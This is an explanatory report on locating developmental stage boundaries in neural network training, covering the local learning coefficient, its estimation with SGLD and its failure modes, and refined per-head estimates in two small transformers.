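# Locating Developmental Stage Boundaries from Training Checkpoints

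## Stages, checkpoints and the two example models

A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. At each training step, an optimizer computes the *loss* on a batch of examples, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Researchers who study how a network develops save copies of the parameters during training. Each copy, called a *checkpoint*, is a complete network, so they can feed text to the checkpoint from step 900, read its predictions, inspect its internals, and then do the same with the checkpoint from step 1,000.

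Dividing a series of checkpoints into stages means picking a few training steps and claiming that the network was changing in one way before each step and in another way after it. Each of these steps is a *stage boundary* (some early texts use the term "milestone"). A *stage* is the stretch of training between two boundaries, in which one kind of change seems to dominate. The loss falls through most of training, so almost any step separates a worse network from a better one. A boundary is therefore worth drawing only if the kind of change, and not just the amount, differs on its two sides.

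### Two small transformers

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the two networks this report uses as examples. Both are tiny versions of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models.

One of the two example models predicts text. It reads a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over positions and texts. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, a network that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of ln 5,000, or about 8.5. Information moves between positions only through *attention heads*. At each position, a head computes weights over the current and earlier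 positions and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The network has two layers of eight heads each and lacks the feed-forward layers that most transformers put between attention layers.

A network like this can make a fair guess at the next token from the current one alone, using the frequencies of *bigrams*, or pairs of adjacent tokens. In *in-context learning*, the network also uses earlier parts of the input to improve its later predictions, while its parameters stay fixed. One mechanism for this is the *induction circuit*, which uses two heads in different layers. The head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. The head in the second layer then finds a position whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of the token there. If "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in a story, the circuit raises the probability of "ley"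 the next time "Durs" appears.

The other network does regression. Every training sequence has its own random rule, a vector $\mathbf{t}$ of four numbers, and consists of up to eight pairs $(x_k, y_k)$ with $y_k = \mathbf{t}\cdot x_k$ plus noise of variance 0.125. The network must predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the pairs before it, and the loss is the squared error. Since $\mathbf{t}$ changes with every sequence, the parameters cannot store it, and the network has to infer it from the context. This artificial task is useful because it has known reference losses. Always predicting zero gives an average loss of 4.125, and no method can get below 0.125 on average.

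| | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3,355,016 | 51,717 |
| Layers and heads | 2 layers of 8 heads, attention only | 2 layers of 4 heads, with feed-forward layers |
| Training data | about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection | 128 million random sequences |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Checkpoints | every 10 steps; most analyses use every 100 | 190: 100 evenly spaced, 90 logarithmically spaced |
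| Learning rate | constant | rises for the first half of training, then falls |
| Runs in the main comparison | 1 | 5 |

A scheduled change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, could by itself alter the course of training. This cannot explain any boundary in the language model, where the rate was constant, but it may have influenced the regression transformer, where the rate peaked at step 250,000.

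### Where the idea came from

The terms "stage" and "landscape" come from embryology. In 1957 the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as moving down a landscape, from an unspecialized state at the top to its final type at the bottom, passing the same landmarks as every other cell of its type. The mathematician René Thom later connected those landmarks with singularities, special points in the geometry of the function that drives the motion. In the simplest version, the landmarks are *critical points*, where the slope is zero in every direction, and the stages are the paths between them.

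For one class of neural network this picture can be worked out exactly. Linear networks multiply their input by one set of weights after another, with nothing nonlinear in between. The smallest has two parameters and computes $abx$. Suppose the right answer is $sx$ for some positive $s$, so that the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$. At $a=b=0$ both derivatives vanish although the loss is far from its minimum. That point is a saddle: the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If training starts close by, with $a=b$ and a tiny product $u=ab$, then in the limit of small steps

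$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

While $u$ is tiny, almost nothing happens. Then $u$ grows exponentially and levels off at $s$, reaching half its final value at time $\ln(s/u_0-1)/(2s)$, where $u_0$ is the starting value. With $u_0=10^{-8}$, that time is about 4.8 for $s=2$ and 9.2 for $s=1$. In a network with one part for each of these values of $s$, the loss therefore stays flat, drops, flattens again and drops again, and the network learns the stronger pattern in the data first.

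In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) extended this to larger linear networks. They showed that training from very small initial weights moves from the saddle at the origin to a second saddle, where the network has learned a single direction in the data, and they conjectured that a sequence of saddles follows. Nonlinear networks are harder to analyze. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which such networks passed through several plateaus, but its theory covers only the first escape from a saddle. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) continues the same line of work.

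*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported a "phase change" in transformer language models with more than one layer. In a narrow window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved abruptly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gave a theoretical analysis of the timing in a simplified task and architecture, and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

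In 2023 researchers working on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics suited to models with redundant parameters, turned these strands into a program called *developmental interpretability*. They proposed to explain a trained network by the transitions that built it, much as embryologists explain an organ by its growth. They held that enough of what a network learns arises in transitions to organize the study of it, though not that all of it does. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the method as treating training as if it were an idealized Bayesian learning process, deriving predictions about stages from the theory, and testing them on networks trained in the ordinary way. The program has since spread beyond prediction tasks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies it to an agent that learns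 a route through a grid, and finds plateaus in regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

### Jumps, phase transitions and stages

Many writers in this literature use "phase transition" loosely, for any curve that stays flat and then changes quickly. It helps to distinguish three things.

A sudden jump in one metric can come from the choice of metric. Suppose a network scores a point only if it gets ten tokens right in a row, and its chance of getting each token right climbs steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 to 0.99. Its chance of a perfect answer goes from 11% to 60% to 90%, even though nothing abrupt happened inside the network.

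Calling a change a *phase transition* makes a claim about its mechanism, namely that the system moved from near one critical point of a potential to near another as a control variable passed a critical value. Such a claim should specify the potential and the variable. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) identifies both for a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. The network's weights form six vectors in a plane, and certain arrangements of these vectors into regular polygons are critical points of the loss. The paper distinguishes dynamical transitions from Bayesian ones.

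In a Bayesian phase transition the control variable is $n$, the number of training examples, and the potential is the free energy. For a region of parameter space around critical point $\alpha$ this is approximately

$$F_n(\alpha) \approx nL_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha \log n + c_\alpha,$$

where $L_\alpha$ is the loss there, $c_\alpha$ is a constant and $\lambda_\alpha$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when more changes to the parameters leave the loss alone. Bayesian learning favors the region with the lowest free energy. With few examples a simple solution can win despite a high loss. As $n$ grows the first term takes over, and the preference switches to a more complex solution with a lower loss. The pentagon has loss 0.0687 and coefficient 7, the hexagon 0.0482 and 8.5. The formula put the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling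 placed it between 600 and 700.

In a dynamical transition, the parameters linger near one critical point and later near another within a single training run, without coming near any other in between. Chen and colleagues saw many of these as plateaus and drops in the loss, but they never saw a run go from pentagon to hexagon. A Bayesian transition can thus exist without a dynamical counterpart, for instance when a high barrier separates the two regions. The researchers conjectured that every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian one, but their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed.

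A stage can be gradual and need not involve a proven phase transition. Hoogland and colleagues chose the word "stage" because "phase transition" wrongly suggests speed; in developmental biology, such transitions can take days. One of the five stages they report for the regression transformer runs from step 126,000 to step 320,000, well over a third of training. They hypothesize that at a boundary some part of the network is at a critical point for some part of the data, but they don't expect the boundary to be a critical point of the whole loss. They acknowledge that their method goes beyond what the theory justifies, so for transformers "stage" is an empirical label. A stage can be labeled before anyone has explained what happens in it. For example, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) restates the five stages of the language model and lists the main changes in the last one as undetermined.

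### Why the loss curve is not enough

If every boundary were a saddle of the full loss, the stages would appear as flat stretches in the loss curve. This does happen in some tasks. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports clear steps in the test loss of transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, as the networks learned successive levels of the grammar's rules. Hoogland and colleagues could also see the first two boundaries clearly in the regression transformer's loss.

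In contrast, the language model's test loss has no clear plateaus, and it shows no visible change at several of the proposed boundaries.

Averaging is a large part of the reason. A change that improves one token in a hundred by a full unit moves the mean by only 0.01, and gains can offset losses. Olsson and colleagues followed individual tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* through their phase change. The network got much better at finishing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Both effects arose because the network had started repeating earlier patterns, and they push the average in opposite directions. That phase change was still big enough to leave a bump in the loss curve, but they point out that many abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, would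 be microscopic on it.

A stage boundary that does not show up in the loss might be an artifact of the method that found it, so it needs independent evidence.

Researchers try to locate stage boundaries with three kinds of method. They can estimate the local learning coefficient at each checkpoint and place boundaries where the estimates level off. In an approach called essential dynamics, they record the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, reduce the record to a few dimensions, and look for turns in the resulting path. They can also build a probe, which measures one specific behavior or internal structure, and note when its value begins or stops changing. Unlike the other two methods, probes require researchers to guess in advance what the network is learning.

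## Estimating the local learning coefficient at one checkpoint

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures a solution's complexity in the free energy formula above. To plot it over training, researchers need its value at every checkpoint. They can't compute this value exactly for networks like the two example models, so they estimate it by repeatedly perturbing the checkpoint's parameters at random and recording how much the loss increases.

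### Counting good parameters

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined the LLC through volume. Take a parameter vector $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss $\ell$, so that no nearby vector has a lower loss. Draw a small ball around it, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds $\ell(w^*)$ by less than $\epsilon$. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to

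$$V(\epsilon) \sim c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The constant $c$ and the multiplicity $m$, a whole number, have a weaker effect on how fast the volume shrinks. Strictly, $\ell$ is the average loss over all the data the network could receive, but in practice researchers use $\ell_n$, the average loss over $n$ examples.

Examples with two parameters show what the exponent measures. For $\ell = w_1^2+w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $\ell = w_1^4+w_2^4$, the region keeps its shape as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and its width is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$. Its area is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. For $\ell = w_1^2w_2^4$, the loss is zero along both axes, and the region is a cross. Its area within the square where both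 parameters lie between −1 and 1 is $8\epsilon^{1/4}-4\epsilon^{1/2}$. The first term dominates when $\epsilon$ is small, so $\lambda=1/4$.

Dividing the tolerance by 16 therefore cuts the area by a factor of 16 for the disc, 4 for the quartic and about 2 for the cross. A lower LLC means a larger fraction of the neighborhood stays within the tolerance as the tolerance shrinks. The logarithm matters for losses like $w_1^2w_2^2$, where the area is $4\sqrt{\epsilon}+2\sqrt{\epsilon}\log(1/\epsilon)$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$.

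When the loss is a sum of separate terms, a squared parameter adds 1/2 to the LLC, a parameter raised to the fourth power adds 1/4, and an unused parameter adds nothing. A network with $d$ parameters can thus have an LLC of at most $d/2$, which is about 1.68 million for the language model and 25,900 for the regression transformer. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the tolerance is halved.

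### Why the LLC is not curvature

Machine learning researchers have long described minima as sharp or flat, but the LLC differs from their usual measure of this, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). For $\ell = aw_1^2+bw_2^2$, the area where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is $\pi\epsilon/\sqrt{ab}$, so making the valley 100 times steeper in both directions divides the constant by 100 but leaves the exponent of $\epsilon$, which is the LLC, at 1. Conversely, $w_1^4+w_2^4$ and $w_1^2w_2^4$ have the same Hessian at the origin, all zeros, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Curvature does change, since measuring a parameter in units ten times larger multiplies its curvature by 100.

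The two quantities also moved in opposite directions in a real network. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of the paper that introduced the example models, compares estimated LLCs for the regression transformer with the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising, and from about step 120,000 the curvature rose while the LLC was falling. The Hessian statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries, but this can't establish which measure divides training better, because the researchers had used the LLC to draw the boundaries.

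### From volume to an average

Measuring a volume in three million dimensions is hopeless, but averaging a loss is easy. The estimator uses random parameter vectors drawn from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The first term favors vectors with low loss. Its strength depends on the *inverse temperature* $\beta$, which always appears multiplied by $n$. The second term favors vectors close to the checkpoint, and $\gamma$ is the *localization strength*. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these vectors, multiplied by $n\beta$:

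$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

A calculation without localization shows why this gives the exponent. If the volume below a rise of $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, then the volume density at a rise of $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The distribution weights this density by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. The average rise is then $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

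Localization spoils the neat result. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, work out what the estimator returns for a purely quadratic loss with curvature $\mu_i$ in direction $i$:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

In theory, a steep direction and a shallow one both add 1/2. In the estimate, a steep direction adds nearly that much, but a shallow one adds almost nothing if $n\beta\mu_i$ is far below $\gamma$. With the language model's values of $n\beta=21.7$ and $\gamma=100$, a curvature of 46 adds 0.45, a curvature of 4.6 adds 0.25, and a curvature of 0.46 adds 0.045. The estimate therefore depends on how steep the directions are, although the LLC itself does not. If the estimate rises between two checkpoints, the network may have become less degenerate, or some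 directions that already counted toward the LLC may have become steeper.

### Sampling with SGLD

Researchers cannot draw independent samples from this distribution for a whole network. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which produces approximate samples by walking around the checkpoint. Each walk is called a *chain*. It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\Big]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t,$$

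where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. In one step, the program

1. draws a batch of $m$ examples and computes their loss $\ell_m$ and its gradient at the current parameters;
2. moves the parameters against the gradient, towards lower loss;
3. moves them back towards the checkpoint by a fraction $\eta\gamma/2$ of their displacement;
4. adds an independent random number with variance $\eta$ to every parameter.

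(This is the update as Lau and colleagues give it. The appendix of Hoogland and colleagues prints it with the drift's sign reversed and $\gamma$ halved, evidently a misprint.)

The noise drives the chain uphill and away from the checkpoint, while the other two terms pull it back. Once these effects balance, the parameters the chain visits are approximately samples from the distribution. Before then, the losses are too low because the chain started at the checkpoint, so researchers often discard the early steps, called the *burn-in*. They average the batch losses over the remaining steps of all chains, subtract the checkpoint's loss, and multiply by $n\beta$.

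Hoogland and colleagues used the following settings at each checkpoint.

| | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 |
| Burn-in | none listed | first 1,000 steps |
| Step size $\eta$ | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| $n\beta$ | 21.7 | about 67 |
| Localization strength $\gamma$ | 100 | about 67 |
| Batch size $m$ | 100 | 1,024 |
| Cost for one training run | about 200 GPU hours | up to 72 CPU hours |

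For the regression transformer, they list the coefficients of the gradient and the pull after multiplying them by half the step size. Both listed values are 0.01, so each coefficient is about 67. For the language model, they give $\gamma$ as 100 in the text but 200 in the table of settings.

With these settings, the pull towards the checkpoint closes 5% of the gap per step in the language model, so even the flattest directions settle within a few dozen steps. In the regression transformer it closes 1% per step, and they settle within a few hundred. The chains for both models are long enough by this standard.

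The temperature is a bigger departure from theory. Lau and colleagues set $\beta=1/\log n$ because the average loss approximates the free energy at that value. With a million examples, $n\beta$ would be about 72,000. The gradient term would then be so strong that the chains would need smaller steps, and far more of them, to explore. Hoogland and colleagues replaced $n$ with the batch size, which gives $n\beta = 100/\log 100 \approx 21.7$. Their sampling temperature is therefore more than 3,000 times the theoretical value. Since the average rise in loss is $\hat\lambda/(n\beta)$, an estimate of 21.7 corresponds to a rise of one unit, enough to undo a good deal of training, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit where the rise goes to zero.

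Estimation can also take more compute than training. The regression transformer's 190 checkpoints took 50,000 sampling steps each, or 9.5 million in total, while training took 500,000 steps. For repeat runs of the language model, Hoogland and colleagues reduced the compute to about 2 TPU hours per run by using fewer chains. They also reset the random seed at every checkpoint so that the batches and noise were the same each time, which makes the curve smoother.

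### How sampling fails

Hoogland and colleagues check a chain by plotting its *trace*, the running estimate after each step. A healthy trace starts at zero, climbs and levels off. They describe three ways a trace can go wrong.

The trace may diverge. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, each step multiplies the displacement from the checkpoint by $1-\tfrac{\eta}{2}(n\beta\mu+\gamma)$ before adding noise. If that factor is below −1, the chain overshoots the checkpoint by more each time. With the language model's settings, this happens in any direction with curvature above about 180.

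If the step size is too small, the trace is still rising when the chain ends, and the estimate is too low. Longer chains fix this but take more compute.

In an *escape*, the chain moves to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint. The trace rises at first, then turns downwards and can fall below zero. Stronger localization prevents escapes but also suppresses the contribution of gently curved directions. Hoogland and colleagues therefore recommend the weakest localization that keeps the chains from escaping, and the largest $n\beta$, up to the theoretical value, that keeps them stable.

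They chose settings for the regression transformer with a grid search on its last checkpoint, then tried them on several earlier ones. The second check is needed because the landscape changes during training. Suppose the curvature in the sharpest direction is 100 at the end of a run but was 200 near the start. With the language model's settings, chains from the last checkpoint would be stable and chains from the early one would diverge. The same settings have to work at every checkpoint because the estimate depends on $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, and retuning them partway through would put a bend in the curve that the network didn't cause.

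### Checking estimates against known answers

A trace that levels off could still level off at the wrong value. Deep linear networks are the best place to check for such errors because mathematicians have worked out their exact LLCs. Lau and colleagues found close agreement between estimated and theoretical values in linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, both at constructed minima and at parameters found by ordinary training.

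In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested LLC estimates on minima they had constructed so that they knew each one's LLC. This was a harder test than that of Lau and colleagues, who had compared estimates at randomly generated minima with the lowest LLC of any minimum of the network, which is only a lower bound on the LLC of a particular minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland used the most degenerate minima in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and ordinary minima in networks of up to about 10,000. They ran five samplers over a range of step sizes. Plain SGLD could get the average right, but many of its chains diverged at the step sizes where it did. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks in the right order.

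For finding stages, ranking LLC values correctly matters more than estimating each one accurately. A method that always returned 80% of the true LLC would still put every plateau in the right place. In these tests, plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at ordinary minima but consistently too low at highly degenerate ones. If the same holds in transformers, the SGLD curves for both example models exaggerate the drop in the LLC whenever the network becomes more degenerate.

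Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated LLCs in a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version of SGLD returned invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate. They recommend the RMSProp version partly because its failures are easier to notice. No theorem guarantees that any of these samplers converges on such loss landscapes. The standard proofs require a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and even linear networks with more than one layer exceed that limit.

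For large language models the evidence is indirect. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive sampler to estimate LLCs for checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also rounded each checkpoint's parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. A network with a high LLC leaves less room for error in its parameters, so it should need finer rounding. The number of values required grew linearly with the estimated LLC over a large part of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Rounding doesn't use SGLD, so this is a real cross-check. But both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate well even if they were unrelated. Urdshals and colleagues also left some checkpoints out of the linear fits, and they expect a gap between their estimates and the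 true values. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) runs the same sampler on a larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but to estimate a different quantity.

Ji and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they estimated the LLC at all 154 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, one network component at a time. Under standard settings, the SGLD chains moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were hardly local. When they strengthened the pull toward the checkpoint enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little besides the pull. They then used a sampling method that rejects any parameters at which the predictions change noticeably. In that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, so the estimate contained almost none of the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from a count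 of curved directions. Terms beyond curvature typically made up 0.03% of the estimate.

As Ji and colleagues' model learned to match brackets, changes in the far-ranging SGLD estimate still tracked how well the model's internal state recorded the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a rank correlation of 0.46. None of the strictly local measurements tracked this. An SGLD curve can evidently follow development without measuring the local quantity it is meant to estimate. The study covered only one model on one artificial task, so this may not hold widely.

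### Checkpoints that are not minima

The largest gap between theory and practice is that the definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one, and the loss keeps falling as training continues. The theory doesn't define an LLC at such a checkpoint, although the estimator still returns a number.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out that number for the simplest slope, a loss with gradient $g$ and no curvature at all:

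$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

The estimate is negative, although a true LLC cannot be. The chain drifts downhill until the pull toward its starting point stops it, so it spends its time at lower loss than it started with. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) interprets negative estimates as a sign that the starting point was not a minimum. Cai found large negative estimates in five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The average was −3,161 after one pass through the data and stayed negative until about the ninth.

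Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that the estimator had worked on parameters found by ordinary training, that Chen and colleagues had obtained sensible values throughout training in their toy model, and that their own estimates were stable at every stage once localization was strong enough. They call the lack of a theoretical explanation an open problem, and suggest that the estimates may describe a different function, for which the current parameters are at a critical point.

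Stability is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because a strong enough pull toward the checkpoint makes almost any estimate stable. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses a localization strength of 10,000 and reports that five repeat runs at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint varied by less than 5%. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that its estimates are accurate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides an example where the pull was too strong. Its estimates covered only eight directions in parameter space, where an ordinary quadratic minimum should give 4 and a purely quartic one 2. The pull overwhelmed the faint curvature in those directions, so the estimates could not distinguish the two cases.

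A short calculation shows what strong localization does on a slope. When $\gamma$ is much larger than $n\beta$ times any curvature, and higher-order terms are negligible, the estimate becomes approximately

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{\gamma}\left(\frac12\sum_i\mu_i-n\beta\lVert g\rVert^2\right).$$

Increasing $\gamma$ shrinks the whole expression but doesn't change the balance inside the brackets, so the slope's relative effect on the estimate stays the same. Lowering $n\beta$ does reduce the slope's share, so the high temperature that Hoogland and colleagues chose for practical reasons may have helped. A large network can also have many curved directions, whose sum may outweigh the slope, and this could explain why so many published estimates are positive. But in this regime the estimate is just a rescaled Hessian trace. The regression transformer was not in this regime for the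 whole run, since its estimated LLC and its Hessian trace moved in opposite directions for long stretches.

The slope matters for stage boundaries only if it can change the shape of the curve. Cai's experiment suggests that the treatment of the baseline can change that shape. Cai computed the standard estimate, then replaced the checkpoint's loss with the lowest loss along the chain, and finally used a method that needs no baseline because it relies on how much the loss varies along the chain. This variance method evaluates each set of parameters on several batches so that it can subtract the variation that comes from the choice of batch.

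| Passes through the data | Checkpoint's loss as baseline | Chain's lowest loss as baseline | Variance method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 228 |

The standard estimate rises throughout, the second falls throughout, and the third, from the variance method, falls and then recovers. The variance estimate reached its minimum between passes 37 and 49 in all five networks, so someone looking for boundaries would find one there with that method and none with the other two. Cai does not claim that the variance curve is the true LLC curve. A slope raises the variance estimate by the same amount that it lowers the standard estimate, and that amount depends on the localization.

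A more radical repair is to replace the loss with a measure of how far the perturbed network's predictions diverge from the checkpoint's own. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, which is the property Hoogland and colleagues were looking for in their unknown function. Ji and colleagues work with this divergence, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses it to measure volumes around networks far from any minimum of the loss, with few samples and no localizing term. The result measures how tightly the parameters fix the network's current predictions, including the wrong ones, so it is a different quantity from the LLC, and its curve may level off at different training steps.

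## LLC curves for single components and data sets

With an LLC estimate for every checkpoint, researchers can plot a curve for the whole training run and place stage boundaries where it levels off. Hoogland and colleagues did this for the language model and drew boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, which divide its training into five stages, LM1 to LM5. The estimate falls slightly during LM3 and rises during the other four.

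But a single LLC curve for a whole network can miss changes within it. If one attention head becomes more complex between two checkpoints while another becomes simpler by the same amount, the whole-network estimate may not change. A change confined to one head is also easy to overlook. In the language model, the whole-network estimate reaches roughly 150, while the estimates for most heads end training between 20 and 50, so a change of 5 in one head is only about 3% of the total. The choice of data can also hide changes. If the network improves on code but the loss is averaged mostly over prose, the curve barely changes.

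### Restricting the LLC

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced *refined LLCs* to isolate such changes. Choose a component $V$, such as one head, and a data distribution $q'$. Hold every parameter outside the component at its checkpoint value. Let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the component's parameters at which the loss on $q'$ stays within $\epsilon$ of the checkpoint's loss. The refined LLC is then

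$$\lambda(w^*;V,q') = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}.$$

Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies $\epsilon^\lambda$ by $2^{-\lambda}$, so the exponent $\lambda$ is the same as before. A *weight-refined* LLC covers one component and keeps the training data. A *data-refined* LLC covers all the parameters but uses different data. Researchers can also combine the two refinements. To estimate a refined LLC, they update only the chosen component with SGLD and draw batches from the chosen data. Wang and colleagues ran 4 chains of 200 steps, with $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$.

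The LLCs of the components don't add up to the LLC of the network. For example, suppose the loss is $(u+v)^2$, with one parameter in each component. Each parameter has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the pair also has an LLC of 1/2, because $u$ can rise while $v$ falls without changing the loss. The sum can also be smaller than the LLC of the whole. For $w_1^2w_2^4$ at the origin, each parameter alone has an LLC of 0, and the pair has 1/4. A head's curve therefore describes how tightly the data constrain that head given the current state of the rest of the network, so it can bend because a different head changed.

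Changing the data also makes the checkpoint less likely to be at a minimum, since the model was trained to minimize the loss on general text, not on code. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their LLC values are accurate, but they expect the ranking of the heads to be right.

### How the heads' curves separate

Wang and colleagues used the same two-layer language model and estimated an LLC curve for each of its 16 heads. They also sorted the heads by function, without using the LLC. For each head, they replaced the output with its average (*mean ablation*), collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and looked for patterns in them. In their notation, 1:6 is head 6 in layer 1, with both numbers counted from zero.

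| Type | Heads | Behavior at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | attend to the token just before |
| Current-token | 0:5 | attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text |
| Multigram | the other eleven | recall common token sequences; 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 specialize in brackets and other paired expressions |

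The heads' curves look much alike early in training, then diverge. Heads of the same type end up with curves of similar height and shape that turn at similar steps. Four clustering algorithms, which had no access to the types, all separated layer 0's previous-token and current-token heads from its multigram heads. Three of the four separated the two induction heads from the rest of layer 1. With four groups, three algorithms, though not the same three, also grouped the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5 together as a pair.

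The clustering is suggestive at best, because there are only eight curves per layer and the number of clusters was chosen by eye. Clusters fitted to one training run mostly carried over to three others, which gives the result some support, though in one of these runs a previous-token head was assigned to the wrong group. Multigram heads that had memorized more different sequences also had a higher final LLC, with an $R^2$ of 0.78 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 1. This is consistent with interpreting the LLC as the amount of information stored in a component.

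### What code reveals about the induction heads

Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have higher LLCs on GitHub code than on the training data, and that heads storing phrases rare in code would have lower ones. Both predictions held. The two induction heads finish training with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but on code, head 1:6 has a clearly higher LLC than the other. Ablation supports this difference, since removing 1:6 harms the model's predictions of repeated punctuation and symbol patterns more than removing the other head does.

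The code curves also show that the two heads formed at different times, since the curve for 1:7 peaks several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. To check this, the researchers ablated one head at a time and measured how much better the network predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Each head's contribution to this improvement appeared at about the time its code curve peaked. The whole-network list has a single stage, LM4, for the formation of induction heads.

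### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues found a previously unknown circuit by using the predictions of a one-layer transformer as data. Such a network can learn simple *multigrams*, which are common sequences of a few tokens, possibly with gaps, but it cannot coordinate heads in different layers. The researchers replaced the usual loss with the divergence between the one-layer network's predictions and those of the model they were studying. A head's LLC under this loss roughly measures how much of what the one-layer network learned is also stored in the head.

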